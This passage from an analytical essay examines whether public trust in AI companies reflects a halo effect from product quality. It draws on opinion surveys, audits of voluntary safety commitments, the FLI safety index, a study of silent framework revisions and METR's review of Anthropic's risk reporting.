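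Answers to more general questions about AI depend even more on wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that many people choose a neutral answer if there is one. In a Pew survey, 37% did so and only 9% were more excited than concerned. By contrast, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports that 46% of Americans had a favourable view of AI in October 2026 and 45% an unfavourable one.

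Trust is higher in many other countries. In early 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, and 48% trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The question covered any company that uses AI, such as a bank or a shop, not only developers. Britain is closer to the United States. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though they view tobacco and gambling firms much more negatively.

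### Trust over time

AI products have improved quickly, so a halo effect should have raised trust in their makers. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who said AI does worse than people fell between 2023 and 2026 by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. But the share who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026.

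People's opinion of AI's abilities and their trust both improved between 2023 and 2026, as a halo effect would predict. Trust rose for two years and then fell, but in 2026 it was still somewhat higher than in 2023. Gallup compares the ratings of ability only for 2023 and 2026, so we can't tell whether they were still rising in the year that trust fell.

The ratings of ability also didn't change much. Most of the people who stopped saying that AI is worse than humans now say it is about as good, not better. Even a strong halo effect would produce little extra trust from such a small change. The question about trust was again about businesses in general, so someone's answer might depend more on their employer or insurance company than on OpenAI.

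Morning Consult's figures are more specific to AI, and they also rise and then fall. Laughlin reports that average net trust in ten AI brands (the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) rose from about 6 points in early 2025 to 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Trust therefore appears to rise with use up to October 2025 but to fall as use grows over the next six months.

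University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) compares surveys in 17 countries taken just before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and again two years later. The share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, but in most of the countries people became less willing to rely on AI and saw it as less trustworthy. In the Ipsos surveys, the share of people who trusted their data to companies that use AI was 50% in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 48% in 2025, although the countries weren't exactly the same each year.

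The researchers at the University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that people who started using AI discovered its limitations, such as made-up answers. If so, the fall in trust could itself be a halo effect, in which people judged AI less safe because its abilities had disappointed them.

Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT rose in 12 of the 15 countries that Laughlin compares and fell in the United States, Canada and Australia. Net trust in Google's chatbot Gemini rose in all 15. These rises would fit a halo effect. But ChatGPT is much the same in Brazil and Canada, so improvements to it can't explain why trust in it rose in Brazil and fell in Canada.

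None of these trends isolates a cause, because too many things changed at once. Laughlin points out that trust in the United States began to fall during a wave of bad news about layoffs, privacy and the effects of chatbots on mental health. Suppose (with invented numbers) that better products raised trust by 6 points and bad news lowered it by 10. Trust would fall by 4 points, as in Gallup's survey, despite a real halo effect. It would fall by the same amount if better products had no effect and bad news lowered trust by 4 points.

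More capable products could lower trust in AI companies as well as raise it, because people who worry about losing their jobs have more reason to worry if AI becomes good at those jobs. Gallup found that the share of people expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year.

Public opinion of AI can also change faster than gradual improvements in the technology would readily explain. Navigator Research found that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September 2026, but the gap had disappeared a month later. Some of that change may be chance variation between samples.

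Researchers could survey the same people over several years to see whether those who become more impressed by AI also come to trust its developers more than other people do. They could also test whether trust in a developer rises in the weeks after it releases a much better model, while trust in its rivals stays the same. Morning Consult asks about brands every day, so its data could show this. However, the advertising and press coverage around a big launch could also explain a rise in trust.

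### Heavy users and everyone else

Anthropic separately analyzed the roughly 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. They trusted AI companies more than the general public did, which is what we would expect if good products create trust.

But people who use AI every day also trusted every other institution in the survey more. A helpful chatbot is unlikely to make someone trust their state government, so at least some of the difference must come from who these users are. Anthropic describes them as disproportionately young, male, urban, employed and university-educated. Nearly two-thirds say they try new technology early, compared with 30% of the public. Some may be trusting people who are also willing to try new things.

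Researchers can allow for this by subtracting how much more users trust other institutions. If daily users trusted other institutions 8 points more than the public did, and AI companies 14 points more (both numbers are invented), only the extra 6 points would be specific to AI companies. Even those 6 points might not be a halo effect, because people who distrust AI companies have a good reason not to share their work and private lives with a chatbot. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found a correlation of .48 between trusting AI and using it, which they mainly interpret as trust leading to use.

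Among daily users, 74% wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public, and the two groups wanted it involved in much the same areas. If using good products had convinced daily users that developers behave well without supervision, they would be expected to see less need for government involvement.

But they were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* similarly found, in a 2023 American survey, that people who trusted AI companies or AI technology were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowdowns and bans. People who enjoy a product have a reason to oppose a ban on it, whatever they think of the company, so their support for government involvement is better evidence of whether they trust developers to supervise themselves.

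Trust also varies greatly with income. In Morning Consult's May survey, people earning over $100,000 gave AI companies a net score of +11 for using AI responsibly, while those earning under $50,000 gave them −22. High earners may well have better AI tools at work. They also have more savings to live on if they lose their jobs, and are more likely to own shares in technology companies.

Young Americans are an exception to the link between use and trust. Among people who had heard of at least one AI tool, Verasight found that 80% of 18- to 29-year-olds had used one in the past month, compared with 60% of people aged 65 and over. Yet 53% of the younger group thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly for their own benefit, compared with 39% of the older group. In Gallup's survey, the share of young adults with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%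 in one year, while the share with none rose from 29% to 41%.

General trust probably affects young people's trust in AI companies too, but by lowering it. Laughlin notes that Generation Z, the youngest adults, tend to trust consumer brands of all kinds less than other people do. A halo effect could be raising their trust in AI companies from an even lower starting point.

How often people use AI is also only a rough guide to how good they think it is, since some people use it because their employer tells them to. Anthropic asked people directly how capable they thought AI was at 14 work tasks. It found that 75% thought AI was at least as good as a human at research, and 44% thought so for service and support. The same people also said which institutions they trusted, so researchers could check whether those most impressed by AI trusted AI companies more than did others with the same level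 of trust in the government and independent experts. That would be a better test than comparing heavy users with the public, although it still couldn't show which opinion came first.

### Trusted tools and distrusted companies

People rate AI's safety lower than its ability, which suggests that they don't simply extend their opinion of its abilities to everything else about it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. On average, 65% believed that AI systems are technically able to provide accurate results and a helpful service, but only 52% believed that they are safe and ethical to use. Ability got the higher rating in all 47 countries (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*).

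This gap shows that people can tell the two qualities apart, although a halo effect could still have raised the safety rating. The two ratings tend to rise and fall together across countries. In Egypt, 83% of people thought AI was accurate and helpful and 72% thought it was safe and secure. In Finland, the figures were about a half and a third. This could be because people infer safety from ability, but it could also be because some countries are more optimistic about technology, or because people in some places are more willing to agree with any survey statement. The samples also differ. Stanford HAI notes that respondents in Nigeria were more urban and better educated than the population.

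These questions were about AI systems, and people seem to trust the companies less. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) regularly surveys people around the world about AI, and one round included about 1,058 people in 70 countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* concludes that "people trust the tools while distrusting the companies that build them".

People in the United States also trust ChatGPT more than its maker, OpenAI. Morning Consult asks whether people trust each brand "to do the right thing", and in spring 2026 ChatGPT had a net score of +18 and OpenAI had +9. Few surveys have asked the same question about a product and its developer. Some goodwill towards ChatGPT may still reach OpenAI, since its score is positive, but much of it evidently does not.

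Some people who have heard of ChatGPT may not know that OpenAI makes it. In Verasight's survey, 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports that only 74% of 2,187 registered voters surveyed in March 2026 had heard of OpenAI. People who have heard of ChatGPT but not OpenAI can't extend their good opinion of the product to the company, though they might extend it to "AI companies" in general.

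Morning Consult's May survey also asked Americans which of 32 statements about US AI companies they agreed with. Of those surveyed, 24% agreed that the companies are innovative and have developed impressive technology, but only 13% agreed that they are sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products might do. So at least 11% of respondents, or about 45% of those impressed by the technology, didn't agree that the companies are sincere about limiting harm.

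That doesn't mean they thought the companies were insincere, since few people agreed with any of the positive statements. Even the most popular, that AI companies make information easier to access, got only 31%. When asked about the companies' leaders, 12% agreed that they are generally credible and trustworthy and 28% agreed that they are not trustworthy, which leaves about 60% who agreed with neither. A halo effect could most easily influence people like these, who have no firm opinion. The overall percentages don't show whether people who were impressed by the technology were more likely than everyone else to call the companies sincere, which is what we most want to know.

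### Comparisons between developers

If good products make people trust their developers, the developers with the best products should be the most trusted. Surveys that cover both product quality and trust are hard to find. Verasight asks which AI tools people know and use, but not how good the tools are or how ethical each developer is. The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking by the news site Axios and the polling company Harris, covers several aspects of a company's reputation but combines them into one score.

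In the 2026 ranking, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic might owe its position to the quality of Claude. But in early 2026 it was also in the news for refusing to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Trump administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. People may have ranked the company highly because they approved of the refusal, in which case a halo effect isn't needed to explain its rank.

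The people who rated Anthropic were also an unusual group. Harris asks people to rate only companies they are at least somewhat familiar with, and bases each company's score on about 325 respondents. Alvarez and colleagues found that just 47% of registered voters had heard of Anthropic. People with a postgraduate degree were 26 percentage points more likely to have heard of it than people with no education beyond high school, and Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans.

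The table gives Morning Consult's figures for the share of American adults who trusted each brand to do the right thing in March and April 2026. The last column leaves out people with no opinion.

| Brand | Trust a lot or some | Trust little or not at all | No opinion | Trust, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
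| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |

Nearly twice as many people trusted OpenAI as trusted Anthropic, but Anthropic did better among those who had an opinion. That lead might disappear if more people knew about Anthropic. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes a poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans aged 18 to 34 didn't trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI, and roughly 70% didn't trust OpenAI's Sam Altman to do so. Some of those who didn't trust Amodei may not have known who he was.

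The trust levels in the table are also much higher than the 15% in Anthropic's survey. Most people with an opinion of these brands trusted them. One possible reason is that Gemini and Copilot are products, and people who say a chatbot "does the right thing" may mean that it works. Another is that people knew Google and Microsoft long before either sold chatbots, so their trust in the company may have passed to the product. Laughlin thinks this is happening in Japan, where Google Search is the most trusted brand of any kind and trust in Gemini is rising fast.

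Product usage doesn't explain the order either. In Verasight's survey, almost equal shares had used Gemini (46%) and ChatGPT (45%) in the past month, but people clearly trusted Gemini more than OpenAI. Meta AI had as many people who trusted it as Gemini did and twice as many who didn't. That difference is more likely due to Meta's history with Facebook than to the quality of its chatbot.

In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris Poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Both groups can use the same ChatGPT, so a difference in the product can't explain the growing gap. Anthropic's gap in 2026 was only 1 point. The Harris Poll (2026) concludes that capability and innovation are no longer the main influences on how consumers see AI companies, and that people now ask who benefits and who gets hurt. OpenAI's growing gap fits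 that interpretation, but the poll didn't measure how capable people thought each company's products were.

Two years earlier, Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) had interpreted the ranking differently, arguing that people give higher grades to companies with a proven product. Its evidence was that Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, scored well above Meta, which had only recently launched its chatbots. But an overall reputation score is bound to reflect product quality to some extent, even if people judge a company's ethics completely separately.

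OpenAI's record suggests that a leading product offers limited protection against losing public trust. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) reports that OpenAI's score fell by 5.8 points in a year, one of the largest drops in the ranking. ChatGPT was still the best-known chatbot at the time. The OpenAI board's public fight with Altman, or people's growing worries about deepfakes and jobs, could have caused the drop.

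A better survey would ask people who have used two chatbots to rate both, then ask how likely each developer is to keep a specific promise, such as not releasing a model that fails its safety tests. Researchers could then check whether people who think Claude is better than ChatGPT also think Anthropic is more likely than OpenAI to keep its promise. Someone who trusts everybody will give both companies high marks, so comparing the two marks removes the effect of general trust. Comparing Republicans only with Republicans, and Democrats only with Democrats, would remove much of the effect of party.

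Even this survey couldn't show which opinion came first. To find out whether people's trust is deserved, researchers would have to compare the survey answers with an independent record of which developers keep their promises.

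## Audits of AI developers' commitments

Several groups have tried to compile a record of whether AI developers keep their commitments. How much extra trust a good product justifies depends on whether developers with stronger models behave better. In the earlier Bayes' rule example of 100 imaginary developers, a small real difference in conduct justified a rise in belief of about five points.

However, a developer that behaves better than its rivals may still break its commitments. For example, a chatbot user could be right that OpenAI is more careful than a weaker competitor but wrong to believe that OpenAI keeps its promises.

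### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether AI companies had kept the promises they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments covered areas such as testing models for dangers, guarding them against theft and marking AI-generated images.

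The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 points out of 30. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The six highest-scoring companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. If membership were unrelated to the scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 8,008. All six scored at least 60%, so the other ten must have averaged between about 35% and 47%. Those ten include companies not known for leading models, such as Adobe and Salesforce. On this measure, the companies closest to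 the frontier did better.

However, the score measures what companies disclose rather than what they do. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything and get no credit. A large developer with a policy department can write up its work much more easily than a small one can. Wang and colleagues also point out that some commitments hardly fit companies that mostly use other people's models. Two of the indicators concern a forum for sharing information, so members of the Frontier Model Forum may have earned points simply by joining.

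The method is also open to CSR-washing. The researchers ignored press reports and leaks, which lets each company control its own score, but also prevents a scandal from lowering it.

The lowest average score, 17%, was for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Each company was scored on three indicators, for a total of 48 possible points, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned the only eight awarded. A zero could mean poor security or a sensible decision not to disclose how the company guards its weights. The public can't tell which, so anyone who believes that a developer keeps this promise is mostly relying on the developer's word.

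### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies less on companies' own accounts. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to June 3 on nine developers, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence included news reports, lawsuits, outside safety benchmark results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

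Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the areas they knew about. They used US letter grades, from A+ (4.3) to F (0), and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six areas. The table shows the overall results and the results for three of the areas.

| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
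|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a developer's plans for keeping control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The best grade in this category was a D+. The experts found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for keeping that control, and ranked them above the others because of their research and their support of outside researchers.

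Disclosure still affects these grades. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. The "current harms" column depends least on that assumption, because it draws mainly on benchmark results and publicly reported incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers that failed on risk assessment, were only a third of a grade behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind in this column. Some of the leaders' advantage in other areas may therefore come from publishing more, not from doing more. (Meta, by contrast, did worse here than either Chinese company, partly because of its record on children's safety.)

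The experts also knew which company they were grading. They may use these companies' chatbots, and they surely had opinions of the companies before they read the evidence. Any correlation between the grades and capability could therefore partly reflect the halo effect that an audit is supposed to help measure. Fortune's ratings have the same problem, although these experts at least had a file of evidence on each company.

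Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks and that several panellists share its concerns. Those concerns probably lower every company's grade without changing the ranking much. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable, which a developer could disagree with even if it ran excellent tests.

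The French company Mistral, which ranked last, told Axios that the method penalises developers who let anyone download their models, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. If the complaint is fair, Mistral deserves a higher rank. But it wouldn't fully explain Mistral's low grade, since Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release model weights and got higher grades.

### Capability and conduct in nine companies

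Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, widely regarded as the makers of the strongest models, took the top three places in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. If capability and conduct were unrelated, the chance of the same three companies leading in both would be 1 in 84. DeepSeek came eighth, near the bottom, and had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose which companies to assess in April 2026.

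The capability order of the other six depends on which benchmark one uses, and it changes from month to month. A single correlation coefficient would therefore look more precise than it is. It is possible, though, to work out the range it must fall in. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Its formula for nine companies is

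1 − 6D / 720

where D is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. Suppose that the same three companies lead both rankings, but that capability and safety run in exactly opposite orders within the top three and within the other six. D is then 8 + 70 = 78, and the correlation is 0.35. That is the lowest it can be. If all the orders match, it is 1, and the average over every possible arrangement is 0.68.

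The correlation is positive as long as those three companies have the strongest models, but nine companies are too few to show how strong the relationship is in general. Even if the measured correlation were 0.68, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9.

The institute mostly picked developers at or near the frontier, so the index can't show how the hundreds of smaller AI companies behave. The nine developers also aren't independent of each other, since the top four are all American and share much the same laws, journalists and pool of staff. The ranking changes quickly as well. In about half a year, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

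A correlation of this kind wouldn't show that capability causes good conduct. Money could produce both, or employees who care about safety might also happen to be good engineers. But a chatbot user could still infer a company's conduct from its product, because that inference requires only a correlation.

### Pledges to pause

Several developers once promised to stop work on a model if it came too close to a specified level of danger. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such pledges. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if necessary, but under the third version of its framework it would consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind effectively cancelled the pause commitments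 in earlier versions of its framework, and one expert on the panel found that Meta had also retreated.

These are the four highest-graded companies in the index. Most of the others had little to weaken, because Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a safety framework. Whether the leading developers appear to behave best or worst therefore depends on whether someone counts the promises they made or the ones they weakened.

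A serious argument for the change is that if only the most careful developer stops, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world could end up less safe. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But they would do it only if other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

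Whatever its merits, that position is a much weaker promise than the original pledge, which was reassuring because it did not depend on anyone else. The experts on the panel also worried that if every developer made its standards conditional on its rivals' standards, each could cite the others as a reason to relax its own.

The retreat fits the earlier argument that skill helps a company test its models but does little to make it withhold one. The three leaders earned a C+ for risk assessment, where money and expertise help most, and then loosened the commitment that required restraint. The fit is only rough because the index has no separate grade for restraint.

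### Revisions to safety frameworks

A person who read a company's pledge in 2024 may not know that it has changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often such pledges change. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and any explanations they published for their revisions. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

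Zhu traced 710 individual commitments, such as a promise to run a certain test every six months, and classified each as unchanged, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or added in the newer version. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a bad result.

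Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The table adds up Zhu's counts for each developer.

| Developer | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% |
| Anthropic | 103 | 14 | 48 | 88% |
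| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% |
| xAI | 43 | 23 | 22 | 65% |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 17 | 19 | 58% |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% |

(The first two columns come to 307, one more than Zhu's total.)

The two developers at the top of the safety index are also at the top of this table. This is weak evidence against the idea that the makers of the best models are the most reliable. OpenAI's figure comes from one revision, while Anthropic's comes from two large ones and excludes five smaller revisions that Zhu did not count. Anthropic also had more commitments to lose, since its first framework contained 73, while the oldest version from Naver, a South Korean internet company, contained 17. A company can weaken a detailed framework and still have a stricter one than its rivals.

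The 75% figure also leaves out the 173 added commitments. If we count those as improvements, about 250 changes made the frameworks stronger and 230 made them weaker. That count is too generous, because a new promise to publish a summary doesn't make up for a lost promise to pause, but it does show that developers were adding commitments as well as removing them. Of the roughly 537 commitments in the older versions, about 43% became weaker or disappeared, 14% became stronger and 43% stayed the same.

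Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation of a revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. The question doesn't apply to xAI, which published no explanations. For the other six developers there were 392 material changes:

- Developers fully identified 140 of them (36%).
- They partly identified 134 (34%), for example by mentioning that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive without listing which ones.
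- They did not identify 118 (30%) at all.

Of the changes, 64% were what Zhu calls silent by a strict standard, and 30% by a lenient one. For example, Google DeepMind's framework had described one danger threshold as AI substantially speeding up progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. A later version dropped the number and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

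By the strict standard, 70% of changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu doesn't accuse anyone of concealment, and suggests that the people who write the announcements may simply be keen to talk about what is new. Whatever the reason, anyone who relies on the announcements will think the frameworks have weakened less than they have, regardless of how good the company's chatbot is.

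Anthropic is both the best case and one of the more awkward ones. It is the only developer that has published marked-up copies showing every edit, which it did for five revisions but not for its largest, which loosened the pledge to pause. The announcement of that revision explained at length why Anthropic was loosening commitments of that kind, but by the strict standard it did not disclose 58 of the 86 material changes.

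AI models did most of the coding, which is an important weakness of the study. Anthropic's Claude first sorted the 710 commitments, and Zhu reviewed the doubtful cases. No other person coded them independently. Zhu had Claude repeat the work three times and asked two other Claude models to code a sample of 50. The results agreed closely with the final codes on whether a change was material and which way it went. Agreement was only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.67 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

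Most of those disagreements were about the line between fully and partly announced, and they changed the results by only a few percentage points. On the same sample, the two other models put the strict rate at 52% and 55%, and Zhu's final codes put it at 58%. But models from the same company may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models from different companies would be. There is no sign that Claude's coding favored its maker.

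The results also depend on how finely one divides a framework. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, 49% of changes were silent by the strict standard and 20% by the lenient one. The broad finding, that developers loosen many commitments and clearly announce only some of the changes, is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### An outside check on Anthropic's claims

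All of these audits are based mainly on public documents. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has been able to compare some of what a developer tells the public with what the developer knows internally.

Anthropic's safety policy covers the risk that AI will take over the work of AI research, and sets a threshold meant to give early warning. The company's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, discusses how close its models were to that threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public report stated that AI had greatly sped up the company's research but had not doubled its speed.

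METR also read a private version, which expressed less certainty. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it by the time the review came out in November.

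Anthropic's public statement matched the company's central estimate and, as far as outsiders can tell, was not false. But it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Both omissions made the situation sound more reassuring, and most readers would have had no way to notice them.

METR had raised a similar problem with Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. The argument relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising it. In both reviews, METR accepted the company's main conclusion about the risk but objected to how it had presented the evidence.

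Anthropic had some control over what METR could publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), a companion study of how fast the company's research was speeding up, leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic even had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers a different part of the August report, though the company did not remove anything from it. These reviews let readers rely less on Anthropic's own word, but readers still have to trust METR.

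A company that is open with outsiders gives them more to criticise. Anthropic's August risk report revealed that its filters against bioweapons misuse had been off for 11 months, affecting 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic would gain credit for this disclosure in an audit of openness but lose marks for the gap in an audit of conduct. A developer with the same gap and no risk report would escape criticism for the gap itself. Audits are therefore unfair to open developers if they compare known failures, and to quiet ones if they compare published documents.

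### Relative and absolute conduct

On balance, the evidence suggests that the developers with the strongest models behave better than their competitors. They disclosed more about their White House commitments, and they got the best grades from experts who had also seen news reports and test results. Zhu's counts are the main evidence against them, but those counts favour companies that promised little. A chatbot user who thinks that the maker of an excellent product is more careful than the maker of a mediocre one is probably right, at least about testing and openness. Some of the halo among AI developers is therefore likely to be true halo. Nobody knows how much, because there are few companies to compare and good conduct is hard to distinguish from good paperwork.

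The evidence is much less favorable when developers' conduct is judged in absolute terms. The best overall grade was a C+, and the four companies with the highest grades had all retreated from their pledges to pause. Anyone who believes that a leading developer would stop work on a dangerous model regardless of what its rivals did is relying on a commitment that has been weakened or dropped.

How strongly a top model indicates its developer's good conduct depends on the standard used. If the standard is an overall grade of C or higher, the three developers with the strongest models meet it and the other six do not, so model strength perfectly predicts good conduct among these nine companies. If the standard is a B, none of them meets it, so a strong model is no evidence of good conduct. The pollster's question about whether a company puts safety before profit seems closer to the B standard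 than to the C standard.

Survey percentages measuring public trust and these letter grades have no common scale, so only the order of the companies can be compared. Among people with an opinion, Morning Consult's respondents trusted Google's Gemini most, followed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta AI. The index ranks Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The public and the experts both rank Meta last, but with four companies, they would agree on last place a quarter of the time by chance.

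## What misplaced trust does to the value of a voluntary commitment

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report* that most AI risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. They count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A developer that breaks a voluntary promise mainly stands to lose trust, so misplaced trust makes the promise less reliable only if it reduces how much trust the developer would lose.

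### When a promise is worth keeping

Economists have long treated reputation as a possible substitute for law. Rhee and Valdez list a 1983 model in which reputation can replace formal regulation, and a 1989 model of lending in which a good reputation becomes more valuable over time, which gives companies a reason to take fewer risks.

A very simple model is enough here. A developer that cares only about money keeps a costly promise if

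cost of keeping it < p × s × V + L

where p is the chance that outsiders notice a breach, s is the share of their trust that the developer would then lose, V is what all of that trust is worth to the developer, and L is the expected legal penalty.

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that fails a safety test, and its new model fails. The numbers here are invented. Holding the model back would cost $50 million. No law applies, but outsiders' trust is worth $400 million to the developer. There is a 50% chance that outsiders would notice a breach, and the developer would then lose 40% of their trust. Breaking the promise therefore has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.4 × $400 million = $80 million, so the developer keeps it. If a halo effect makes people more forgiving, so that the developer would lose only 20% of their trust, the expected cost falls to $40 million and the developer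 releases the model.

| Situation | p | s | V ($m) | Expected loss ($m) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.4 | 400 | 80 | Kept |
| Halo makes people forgiving | 0.5 | 0.2 | 400 | 40 | Broken |
| General distrust of AI companies | 0.5 | 0.4 | 200 | 40 | Broken |
| Halo makes people forgiving but also raises the value of trust | 0.5 | 0.2 | 600 | 60 | Kept |
| Low trust, but people react strongly to bad conduct | 0.5 | 0.8 | 200 | 80 | Kept |

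General distrust can weaken a voluntary commitment as much as trust inflated by impressive products. If few people believe a company, it has little to lose by breaking its word, and surveys suggest that American AI companies are closer to that position than to being widely admired. The last row of the table shows that a commitment can still have value when trust is low, as long as people react strongly to what the company does. The level of trust therefore matters less than how much it changes when a developer's conduct changes.

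Even responsive trust gives a company reason to keep a commitment only if losing that trust would hurt the company. Facebook lost much of its users' trust after the Cambridge Analytica story, but people kept using it, so the loss probably cost the company relatively little.

### When a halo makes the penalty larger

Halving s was an assumption, and it isn't obvious that a halo effect would do that. It might even increase the penalty, because people who trusted a company more have more trust to lose.

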